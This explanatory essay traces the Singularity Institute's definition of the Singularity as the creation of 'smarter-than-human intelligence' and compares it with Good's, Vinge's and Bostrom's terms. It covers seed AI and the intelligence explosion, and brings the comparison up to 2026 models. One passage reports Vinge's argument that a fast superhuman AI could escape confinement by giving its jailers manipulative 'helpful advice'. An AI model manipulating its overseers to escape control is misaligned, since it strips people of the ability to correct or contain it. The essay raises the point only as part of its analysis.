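# "Smarter-than-human intelligence": the Singularity Institute's phrase and its replacement by "superintelligence"

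## What did the Singularity Institute mean by "smarter-than-human intelligence"?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit concerned with the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. In the 2000s the institute defined "the Singularity", a word other writers used for several different ideas, as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The phrase covered any mind, biological or artificial, that exceeds the upper limit of human intelligence, even slightly. Writers on AI now more often use "superintelligence", which usually means a mind far above that limit.

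### The institute and its first aim

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, when he was 20 and had been writing about the Singularity online since 1996. In its own history, MIRI gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has worked out how to make such systems safe.

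The founders were in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Yudkowsky (2000) expected it to become capable of destroying humanity, and he wanted an AI to exist first. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he had proposed an institute of this kind seven months earlier, with a target date of 2010 for the whole project, though he would have preferred 2005. He had few moral worries about the AI. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of what supporters of the Singularity stood for, he recalled once being sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. By the time he revised that text in April 2001, he was less certain what such ethics would mean for human beings.

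The institute intended to create smarter-than-human intelligence by building a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but redesigns itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time, until it passes the human level. In April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that supporters could now make tax-deductible donations. A longer version, which appeared on a news site as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave the long-term purpose as building the seed AI that "becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". The word "transhuman" came from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Applied to a mind, it meant "beyond the human level".

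In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described how a program might become more intelligent than its makers. His argument used three quantities: the AI's intelligence, its computing power, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. Over a short period, computing power stays roughly constant, but a more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence. Whether this continues depends on how large each gain is relative to the last. If each gain in intelligence leads to another half as large, the gains add up to only twice the first one, and the AI has, in his word, "bottlenecked". If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process sustains itself. Yudkowsky called the level at which this begins the Transcend Point. At higher levels of intelligence, an AI that could design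 better circuits or nanotechnology would start to increase its computing power as well.

### The parts of the definition

On 1 October 2002 the institute put new introductory pages online, including one titled "What is the Singularity?" (Yudkowsky, 2002, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*). A blog's reprint of that page, *What is the Singularity?* (2010), opens with a one-sentence definition: "The Singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence." Nearly every word in it either excludes something or is meant to leave something open.

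The words "technological creation" excluded philosophy and religion. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky insisted that greater-than-human intelligence had to involve "a hardware improvement, not just a new personal philosophy". His rule of thumb was that pressing a button is technology and chanting a spell is magic. A brilliant idea did not count either, because having one does not involve pressing a button. He expected some people to identify the Singularity with Armageddon or the Age of Kali, and he did not mind as long as they used separate words for the two events. The hardware did not have to be silicon, and he listed "neurohacking", direct tampering with the brain, alongside AI as a proper example.

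The word "smarter" doesn't specify a margin, and Yudkowsky added one when he wanted it. In a December 1999 mailing list post, *Re: purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the goal was a mind "substantially smarter than a human in all domains", including philosophy and science, which would put its intelligence beyond dispute. The institute's definition includes neither "substantially" nor the list of domains, and it has no scale. The closest thing to a scale is an account of smartness that Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, quoted from his own essay "Staring into the Singularity". It describes smartness in terms of what a mind finds obvious, can recognise as obvious in retrospect, can invent and can comprehend. Minds can be ranked this way, since one may grasp what another cannot, but there is no unit for measuring how far apart they are.

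The "human" in "smarter-than-human" meant the upper limit of the whole species rather than the average person. The institute's description of itself, which a blogger copied out in April 2004 in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, said that humanity would soon be able to surpass "the upper limit on intelligence" that had held since the species arose. An AI as capable as an ordinary adult would therefore not have qualified, and neither would a drug that raised everybody to the level of the cleverest people who have ever lived.

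Finally, "intelligence" could exist in any material. The 2004 text named three routes to it: enhancement of the human brain, direct links between brains and computers, and AI. *What is the Singularity?* adds genetic engineering and scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to emulate it. The institute argued that several independent technologies led to the same result, and that any one of them would be enough once it reached a "threshold level of sophistication". The institute itself favored AI. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky called AI the best candidate, partly because he thought it was easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence.

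Two predictions usually accompanied the definition but were not part of it. In the passage that *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* preserves, the institute compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole, saying that people's models of the future break down once it contains minds smarter than their own, just as physicists' models break down there. It also expected the effect to snowball, because technology is a product of intelligence and the first smarter minds could make smarter ones still. Even if both predictions were wrong and a single enhanced human changed rather little, the creation of that person would still have been the Singularity by the institute's definition.

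### Transhumans, superintelligences and Powers

If "smarter-than-human" covers any margin above human intelligence, describing minds far above that level requires another term, and Yudkowsky had one before the institute existed. The clearest evidence is a mailing-list exchange from September 1998. Damien Sullivan, another list member, had suggested that people already produce superintelligences. He pointed out that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that a chief executive's decisions draw on more prior thinking than any one person could do. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity: Horizon*, replied that corporations might count as enhancements but that "superintelligence" was the wrong word for them, because the word had the useful connotation of "something a LOT greater than human". He wanted to keep it for whatever would totally remake the world.

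Two days earlier, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, had stated the same idea as a definition, that something is a superintelligence if it is capable of remaking the world. This defines superintelligence by its effects, which does not quite match his account of smartness. In the exchange with Sullivan, he allowed that a superintelligence might be no smarter than an ordinary corporation if it ran a thousand times faster, since it would get through a year of technological progress every few hours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) was circulating a different test at the time. His *FAQ: superintelligence* required an intellect to greatly outperform the best human brains in practically every field. Both men placed superintelligence far beyond the human limit.

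Yudkowsky sometimes placed "Powers" above even the superintelligences. The name comes from Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where it refers to beings so advanced that people might as well call them gods. He was using it by November 1996, when Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, asked how anybody could imagine the Powers getting to an "intermediate level" and stopping there. *Singularity Analysis* refers to "humans and transhumans and SIs and Powers" (SI being his abbreviation for superintelligence), apparently in ascending order. The *Principles* support that reading, since they list, among the things on which supporters of the Singularity might differ, the size of the gap between humans and transhumans and whether enhancement stops "at superintelligences or Powers or somewhere beyond".

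Yudkowsky did not always keep these levels of intelligence separate. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky 1998) announced a long technical document on seed AI in September 1998 and gave it several joking alternative titles, including "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". The same design would apparently produce both a transhuman and a Power. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), the institute's first long treatment of how to make an AI benevolent, was more careful. It opens with the field's goal of a "human-equivalent or transhuman mind". A few pages later, it introduces "superintelligent" for an AI that acts as the operating system for all the matter in a solar system, and in the same sentence describes a human-equivalent AI that runs a city's traffic lights.

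Yudkowsky expected any AI to spend little time near the line, which helps explain the looseness. The philosopher Max More had granted that AI would reach the human level but doubted that it would go straight on to drastic superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with all the human abilities would already be well past human, because it would also have a machine's speed. He asked readers to picture the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to the chess computer Deep Blue, a player who could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have examined a million moves a fraction of a second later. Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would get stuck somewhere below the human level, break through, and shoot past people before it stopped again.

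Yudkowsky presented this as a guess, and wrote more than once that More could be right. The economist Robin Hanson had already objected in 1996, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted, that whether smarter beings can keep making smarter ones depends on how fast the task gets harder as intelligence rises. If it gets harder fast enough, progress slows. Yudkowsky accepted in *Singularity Analysis* that a shortage of computing power might hold an AI at a merely transhuman level until hardware improved, though he thought this unlikely. In the *Plan*, he set the goal as at least one transhuman "with enough power to prevent catastrophe", a qualification he would not have needed if every transhuman had such power. So he did conceive of minds that were smarter than human but not superintelligent, though he did not expect any to stay at that level for long.

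### The wording from 1996 to 2007

The compound "smarter-than-human" took some years to settle. Yudkowsky (1996) used the three words together on 18 November 1996, when he advertised an essay on the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. The established expression at the time came from Vinge (1993), who had written of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" in *Technological Singularity*. Yudkowsky went on using Vinge's form for years.

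Both forms occur in *The Plan to Singularity*. Yudkowsky introduced the Singularity there as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence", almost word for word the institute's later definition. A few pages later he gave what he called the old definition, "the creation of greater-than-human intelligence". The newer phrase was in the *Plan* by April 2001 and probably, though not certainly, when he published it on 1 January 2000. The surviving copy is version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001, by which time he had marked large parts of the document as obsolete. The announcement he posted on publication day, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), gives a summary and a full table of contents but does not contain the phrase. The surviving text of the *Principles*, dated 19 April 2001, may also differ from the original, but its definitions use "greater-than-human".

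The newer form did not take over immediately. The tax-exemption notice of April 2001 used "transhuman", as did *Creating Friendly AI* that June. In July 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: What is the singularity?*, a long reply about the history of the word, that "Singularity" really meant "the rise of greater-than-human intelligence". The change seems to have come with the institute's writing for the general public. Its introductory page of October 2002 probably included the definition from the start, though the 2010 reprint cannot prove it. By April 2004, the institute was certainly describing its purpose to visitors in terms of "smarter-than-human intelligence" and "smarter-than-human minds".

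By 2007 people outside the institute were using the phrase, but the institute's own publicity for that year's Singularity Summit, its annual conference, did not use it. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007), a news release sent out by the institute's executive director, uses the terms "advanced AI" and "self-improving AI". On the conference website, quoted by a blogger in *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), the organisers wrote that science might move humanity "beyond its boundary of intelligence", a rewording of the old idea of the upper limit. A reader of the technology news site Slashdot told others that the Singularity meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, in a story headlined *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*. Two days later, in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*,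 the journalist Ronald Bailey (2007) reported on the conference for the magazine *Reason* and explained that the institute's chief goal was to make sure that any "smarter-than-human artificial intelligence" would be friendly to humans.

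## How does the phrase differ from Good's, Vinge's and Bostrom's terms?

"Smarter-than-human intelligence" is close in meaning to three other terms: the "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good defined in 1965, Vinge's "greater-than-human intelligence" of 1993, and Bostrom's "superintelligence" of 1998. Vinge's term means nearly the same as the institute's. Good's and Bostrom's terms have a much higher threshold, because a mind slightly above the human limit meets neither definition.

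### Terms for a mind far above the human level

Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore be far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. An enhanced human does not qualify, because the term applies only to machines.

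Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" starts from this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any human. Humans would have built the first one, so a better designer should be able to build a better machine, though Good left that step unstated. The new machine would be a better designer still, and the process would repeat until human intelligence was far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

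The repetition is doubtful. Each machine may be able to improve on the last, but the definition doesn't rule out the improvements getting smaller each time. Hanson raised this objection to Yudkowsky in 1996.

The definition is also stronger than the argument requires. A machine only has to be good at designing machines to start the process, even if it is hopeless at poetry or diplomacy. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) had expected the explosion to begin once a machine was "good enough" to design a better one.

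Bostrom's definition resembles the one Good gave in 1965. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His FAQ of the same year repeated Good's point that this would be the last invention people needed to make. He differed from Good on what the intellect could be made of. He allowed a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and in the FAQ a human brain with extra circuitry. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, he argued, they are not intellects and they do many things worse than one brain does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

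Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, still required a superintelligence to far exceed human minds across many fields, and described three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, is far beyond that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. The collective form partly reversed his 1998 position, since a group of minds far larger or better organised than today's companies might qualify, though the companies themselves still do not.

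### Vinge's lower threshold

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, another copy of the essay from which Yudkowsky had his earlier wording, predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, which he also called superhuman. He gave no margin and no list of fields, and he named four ways in which it might happen:

- Someone might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
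- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as such an entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought improving people with networks and better interfaces was probably a much easier route than AI, because the hardest development problems had already been solved in humans.

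Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a person's running much faster. He used it to argue that nobody could safely confine such a mind. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would have years of its own time to think of "helpful advice" that happened to free it. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which Vinge found hard to describe. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. Bostrom's FAQ makes the same distinction, with the same dog example, but calls the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence.

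Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he expected prediction to fail. He described the event as a point "where our old models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". His closest comparison was the rise of humans among the animals. In notes for a talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) said more mildly that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". But he did not think unpredictable change was enough, because "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He thought the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, meant ordinary technical progress.

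### What the institute took from Good and from Vinge

| Term | How far above humans | Across which abilities | What can qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Far above the cleverest person | All intellectual activities | Machines only |
| Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge) | Any margin | Not specified | Computers, networks with their users, enhanced people |
| Smarter-than-human intelligence (the institute) | Any margin above the upper limit of the species | Not specified | Any mind that technology creates or enhances |
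| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Much smarter than the best brains | Practically every field | Any intellect, whatever it is made of |

The institute used the same threshold as Vinge but wrote "smarter" where he wrote "greater". Most of its routes to such intelligence were also his, though its public lists left out his idea that a computer network might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky also disagreed with Vinge about which route was easiest, expecting AI to come sooner than enhanced people.

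The idea of the feedback loop came from Good, whom Yudkowsky credited in a five-minute talk written for a small conference in 2007. But Good's definition rules out the example Yudkowsky gave, in which people with brain-computer interfaces use their improved intelligence to design better interfaces, and the smarter next generation designs better ones again. Yudkowsky added that improving intelligence "even a little" would make the process accelerate, and compared it to a pen balanced on its end. That explains why a group that cared about the explosion would adopt such a low threshold. If a slight improvement is enough to start the process, the important moment is when somebody first exceeds human intelligence, even by a small margin.

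The institute's writers later described Good as if he had used the low threshold. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credited him with the idea that machines would one day be "smart enough to make themselves smarter", which is closer to his 1959 lecture than to the 1965 paper they cited. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) defined an ultraintelligent machine as any machine "more intelligent than the smartest human" and contrasted it with a superintelligence, which is "much smarter", although Good had written "far surpass". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes Good's words, which make his term and Bostrom's nearly synonymous for machines.

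### Four cases

Suppose an implant makes someone slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person who has ever lived. This is the Singularity under the institute's definition, and Vinge's wording covers it too. Good's term excludes the person both for being human and for being only slightly more intelligent. Bostrom's term excludes the person only because the difference is small, so someone with a much better implant could qualify.

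An ordinary mind emulated on a computer at 1,000 times normal speed is harder to classify. It would do almost three years of thinking in a day. Vinge would call it weakly superhuman, and Bostrom's FAQ uses it as an example of weak superintelligence. But it fits awkwardly with the FAQ's main definition, which requires a mind that greatly outperforms the best human brains. A mediocre physicist given a thousand years might still never think of relativity. Bostrom conceded that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut, and by 2014 he had made speed a separate form of superintelligence.

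Good probably would not have counted the fast emulation as ultraintelligent. He thought machines were faster and people more imaginative, and speeding up an ordinary mind does not obviously make it more imaginative. At the institute, Yudkowsky's early account of smartness implied that the emulation was no smarter than the person it came from. But his test for a superintelligence was whether it had the power to remake the world, and he thought great speed alone might give it that power. Something could therefore be a superintelligence without being smarter than a human.

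All four definitions cover an AI that is far ahead of everyone in everything, and they differ only in timing. Good's and Bostrom's terms describe the arrival of this AI, whereas the institute would place the Singularity earlier, when the first mind passed the human limit, perhaps by too little for anyone to notice.

The remaining case, an AI that proves open theorems but falls short at office work, was hypothetical when these writers chose their terms, but it existed by November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Their best one was slower than that by a tiny factor. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman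 and Junkai Song posted a method that achieves the goal, and wrote that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked and simplified the result.

The same model did less well at ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the October results, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In the November round, which Hong (2026) described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, which is surprising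 given the spanning-tree result.

This AI is not ultraintelligent, because Good required a machine to surpass humans in all intellectual activities. It is not a superintelligence either, because Bostrom's "practically every field" allows only a few exceptions, and planning a project and writing up the findings are too large a part of intellectual work to be among them.

The institute did not specify whether an AI must surpass humans in one field or in every field. If one field were enough, the chess computer Deep Blue would have brought about the Singularity in 1997. If the AI must lead in every field, GPT-6.2 Astra does not qualify, but then the definition needs the words "in all domains", which Yudkowsky used in 1999 and the institute left out. Vinge did not specify this either. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written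 intelligence test. He counted that as an increase over natural intelligence "in some sense", but evidently not as the event he was predicting.

Good's 1959 lecture suggests the more practical question of whether such an AI can design a better one. Inventing algorithms and planning research are both part of that work, so the two results from November support opposite answers.

### One scale, and which humans?

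The last case leads to a general objection, that "smarter" assumes minds can be ranked on a single scale, when people disagree about what the scale would measure. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the institute, acknowledged that intelligence has many competing definitions and that cultures define it differently. Studies they cite found that Chinese people tend to include modesty and perseverance, while Africans emphasise social competence. Current AI is also hard to rank this way. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found Anthropic's newest model often as good as a human expert but well behind people in important parts of many tasks, an unevenness he calls "jagged".

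"Human" is also ambiguous. It could mean the average person, the best person or everybody working together. The institute meant the upper limit of the species, but a reader who sees only the phrase could take it to mean the average adult and set the threshold far too low. Taking it to mean humanity as a whole sets the threshold much higher. Vinge wrote in 2005 that "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If he was right, something smarter than any single human has existed for a long time, and an AI could be smarter than every individual but still less smart than humanity as a whole.

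Yudkowsky's 2007 talk contains a reply to both complaints. He said that the word "intelligence" should make people think of humans as opposed to chimpanzees, rather than of a college professor. Social skills are in the brain as much as calculus is, he argued, and without human intelligence "you're not even in the game". The differences between people are small compared with the gap between the species, so it matters little whether the benchmark is the average person or the best.

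This works well for a mind as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. It does not help with the enhanced person in the first case, whose lead is smaller than the gap between an average adult and a genius. The institute set its threshold at the top of the human range, so whether someone is above it depends on differences that small.

In blog posts of October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed something closer to a measurement. Rank all the possible outcomes of a situation by how much an agent wants them, and count those at least as good as the one it actually gets. The fewer there are, the greater the agent's "optimisation power", which he measured in bits:

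optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

An agent that gets one of the best thousand outcomes out of a billion has landed in the top millionth, which is about 20 bits of optimisation power. Intelligence is then optimisation power divided by the resources used. A program that finds a strong chess move after looking at a hundred positions is more intelligent at chess than one that needs a hundred million to find the same move.

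The formula has no human associations such as modesty and book learning, and it applies equally to a person, an animal or a machine. It also shows why the fast emulation was hard to classify. The emulation is 1,000 times as intelligent as the original person if the resource is time, but no more intelligent if the resource is computing steps.

The optimisation measure cannot compare minds with different strengths, because each score belongs to a particular goal in a particular situation. To give GPT-6.2 Astra an overall score, someone would have to decide how much proving a theorem counts relative to planning a project well. Muehlhauser and Helm preferred "machine superoptimizer" to "machine superintelligence", but admitted that the optimisation idea was also incomplete. Good and Bostrom largely avoided the problem by requiring a lead in every field or nearly every field, since a mind that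 leads in everything has the higher overall score however the fields are weighted.

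## Why did the institute favour this phrase?

Yudkowsky partly explained why the institute chose a looser wording than Good's or Bostrom's. He wanted "Singularity" to have a single meaning and didn't want people to mistake it for a religious idea. Neither reason explains why he didn't define the Singularity as the creation of superintelligence, which would have met both aims equally well.

### One meaning for "Singularity"

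In December 1999, Swaine wrote in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* that the Singularity meant the rapid pace of change and the steep growth of computing power. Yudkowsky objected in a letter headed "The True Name of the Singularity", which the magazine published in March 2000 and he reposted to a mailing list the following year. He granted that people often used the word Swaine's way, but denied that this was its historical meaning.

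According to the letter, the word "singularity" began in mathematics as a name for the point where a function goes to infinity. Physicists applied it to the centre of a black hole, and Vinge borrowed it from them to describe a future with minds more intelligent than the author trying to describe it. Yudkowsky wrote that other people later reintroduced the infinities. Some drew graphs to find a date for Vinge's event. The best-known compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of the brain's power and gave a date of 2035.

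Others asked what would happen after the event, when AIs did the research into faster computers. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and the researchers run on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so computing speed would become infinite by then.

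Yudkowsky thought people had confused the two exercises until any graph that went to infinity counted as a Singularity. His example was world population, which fitted a curve that reached infinity in 2029. That is a mathematical singularity, but it has nothing to do with smarter minds. He concluded that the word really meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the breakdown of prediction that followed from it. The institute's later definition dropped the breakdown of prediction.

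The letter simplifies the history. Von Neumann had already linked his "singularity" to accelerating technology in the 1950s, so Swaine's meaning is older than Vinge's. Yudkowsky had also used the infinite version himself in November 1996, when he worked out the same four years on a mailing list and added, "Mathematically, I believe it's called a 'singularity'." Two years later, he used the word both for a jump in the speed of progress and for the remaking of the world by superintelligences. He labelled each meaning and called the question of which was the real one "a matter of semantics". Even the *Principles* let a supporter define the Singularity by accelerated technological progress. The letter makes better sense as a proposal about how people ought to use the word.

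The main rival to the institute's definition soon became much better known. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, passed on a press release in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of the 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid" and its effects so deep that human life changes irreversibly. If a laboratory secretly built a mind slightly smarter than any human and then switched it off, that would meet the institute's definition but not Kurzweil's, while a transformation of medicine and manufacturing by ordinary scientists within a few years could meet only Kurzweil's.

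Kurzweil did expect much greater intelligence as well. He thinks that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold through merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which reports this forecast, explains the word "Singularity" by a rate of progress that rises toward infinity. But Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" describes exponential growth, and an exponential curve is finite at every date.

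### The three schools

By September 2007 Yudkowsky had changed his approach. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) accepted that people meant different things by the word and tried to keep the meanings apart. For each school he gave a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim":

- **Accelerating change**, Kurzweil's school, starts from the observation that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through. Technology helps to produce more technology, so change speeds up. The strong claim is that it follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which allow fairly precise forecasts of when AI will arrive.
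- **The event horizon** is Vinge's school. Human brains have produced all progress so far, so a technology that improves on them will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can tell where Deep Blue will move without playing chess at its level.
- **The intelligence explosion** is the school of Good and Yudkowsky, in which smarter minds use their intelligence to produce still smarter ones. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it runs into physical limits.

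The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might use Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the strong event-horizon claim implies that no such prediction is possible. The strong explosion claim implies that the prediction is far too low, because the researchers would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. These two claims also conflict with each other, because predicting a rapid rise to superintelligence means predicting what smarter minds will do.

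The institute's definition is useful here because it refers to the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which Vinge's and Good's schools both depend on, without assuming either school's view of what happens next. Kurzweil's school sees the same event as one milestone in a longer trend.

But Yudkowsky also required a "school" to offer more than a definition. He rejected an old proposal from the extropians, a transhumanist group, that the Singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition. The same question applies to the institute's sentence, which gives no reason to expect a smarter mind or to think that one would matter. The arguments about prediction and feedback have to supply those reasons.

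### Keeping religion out

The *Principles*, under the heading "Ultratechnology", required the Singularity to be a natural event that technology brings about. Yudkowsky said he was trying to keep the word "clean" because people easily distort or hijack powerful ideas. He expected "a lot of loonies" once the movement went public. A supporter could have religious motives, provided they stayed out of the engineering.

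He also recognised that thousands of prophecies and rituals involve something people could describe as greater-than-human intelligence. An angel, for example, is presumably smarter than a human. The phrase therefore needs "technological creation" alongside it to exclude religious ideas.

"Ultratechnology" also ruled out destiny. Yudkowsky did not count an event as natural if it was fated to happen whatever people did, or if it happened because morality required it. This suited an organisation that meant to cause the Singularity. Its website called the Singularity "something that we can actually go out and do", in a passage that a critic quoted in the comments on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. Kurzweil, by contrast, thought his trend made the Singularity inevitable. A small nonprofit can try to build a smarter mind, but it is hard to see how it would try to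 create a period of rapid change.

The precaution did little for the idea's reputation, and Yudkowsky was partly to blame. The *Principles* offered everybody "the true Utopia", with endless growth and endless life, in a section headed "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god. In the 2007 essay, he complained about people who learned only that some nerds expected a huge event, and who dismissed it as "geek religion". That same month, a Slashdot reader answered a mathematical objection to the intelligence explosion by joking that this was "the Nerd Rapture" and that heresy would not be tolerated.

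### Why not "superintelligence"?

Yudkowsky did not explain in the letter, the *Principles*, the *Plan* or the 2007 essay why he preferred "smarter-than-human intelligence" to "superintelligence". Even the *Plan*'s long section on "memetics", by which he meant spreading ideas, doesn't discuss the phrase. The closest he came was his 1998 comment that "superintelligence" ought to suggest something a lot greater than human. He may have said more elsewhere, but any fuller explanation based on these texts is an inference.

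The most convincing explanation is that the institute could use the phrase without claiming much. In the memetics section, Yudkowsky rated readers by "shock level", the amount of future technology they were comfortable with, and advised writers not to exceed it by much. He said an article for newcomers should mention AI and nanotechnology but leave out the Powers. It could say that smarter minds were unknowable, but should not mention the feedback loop.

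Yudkowsky had a rule, "Invariance under the whole story", to keep this from becoming deception. A writer could leave things out as long as a reader who later learned everything would not feel lied to. He compared a group of kindly transhumans, working on a human scale, with Powers that rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. He believed in something like the Powers, so describing the kindly group in detail would have been dishonest. He recommended staying vague instead. "Smarter-than-human intelligence" fits both pictures, while "superintelligence" would have suggested the Powers immediately.

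This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky also used the phrase in the *Plan*, which he said was not for beginners, and the institute's introductory page went on to describe the feedback loop. The phrase's low threshold also has a drawback. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2014) discusses the writer Ramez Naam, who used the chip company Intel as an example of a greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky had refused to call corporations superintelligences, but he had weaker grounds for denying that they were "greater-than-human".

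Another possible reason is that the phrase covers enhanced people as well as machines. The institute did care about enhancement. Its press release for the 2010 Singularity Summit, reproduced in *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), mentions brain implants before AI. But Yudkowsky had written in 1998 that surgical enhancement would take years and would have to begin in infancy to be truly effective. Some of his readers overlooked enhanced people. In the discussion where Yudkowsky reposted his letter, another member, J. R. Molloy, gave "Eliezer's definition" as the point when AI exceeds the smartest humans.

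The wish to include enhanced people would explain why the institute did not adopt Good's "ultraintelligent machine", but not why it preferred its own phrase to Bostrom's "superintelligence", which also covers a sufficiently enhanced brain.

The phrase is also easy to understand without a definition, which Yudkowsky valued. He warned that readers would repeat only the highlights of an article to their friends, in the wrong order, so anything in it had to be simple and harmless enough to survive this. But the Slashdot readers who met the phrase in 2007 immediately began to argue about what it measured. One remarked that people may be smarter than a starfish, but nobody is better at being a starfish. The institute had raised this difficulty itself. *What is singularity* (2010), apparently a repost of the institute's introductory page, asks what "smarter-than-human" means and answers that we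 don't know "because we're not that smart".

The institute did not always use the plainer phrase in public, even if it thought the public needed it. The April 2006 press release has "Superintelligence" in its headline and describes the Singularity as a "hypothesized creation of superintelligence". Yudkowsky probably never formally chose between the two terms, and just put Vinge's wording into plainer English.

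### How far the definition spread

The publicity for the Stanford conference shows how far the institute was from getting everyone to use one meaning of "Singularity". Besides the press release, an announcement gave Kurzweil's definition. *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), posted on an events website, defined the Singularity as a development past which present models of the future stop giving reliable answers. A newspaper story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society described it as the point when an intelligence becomes able to improve its own programming rapidly.

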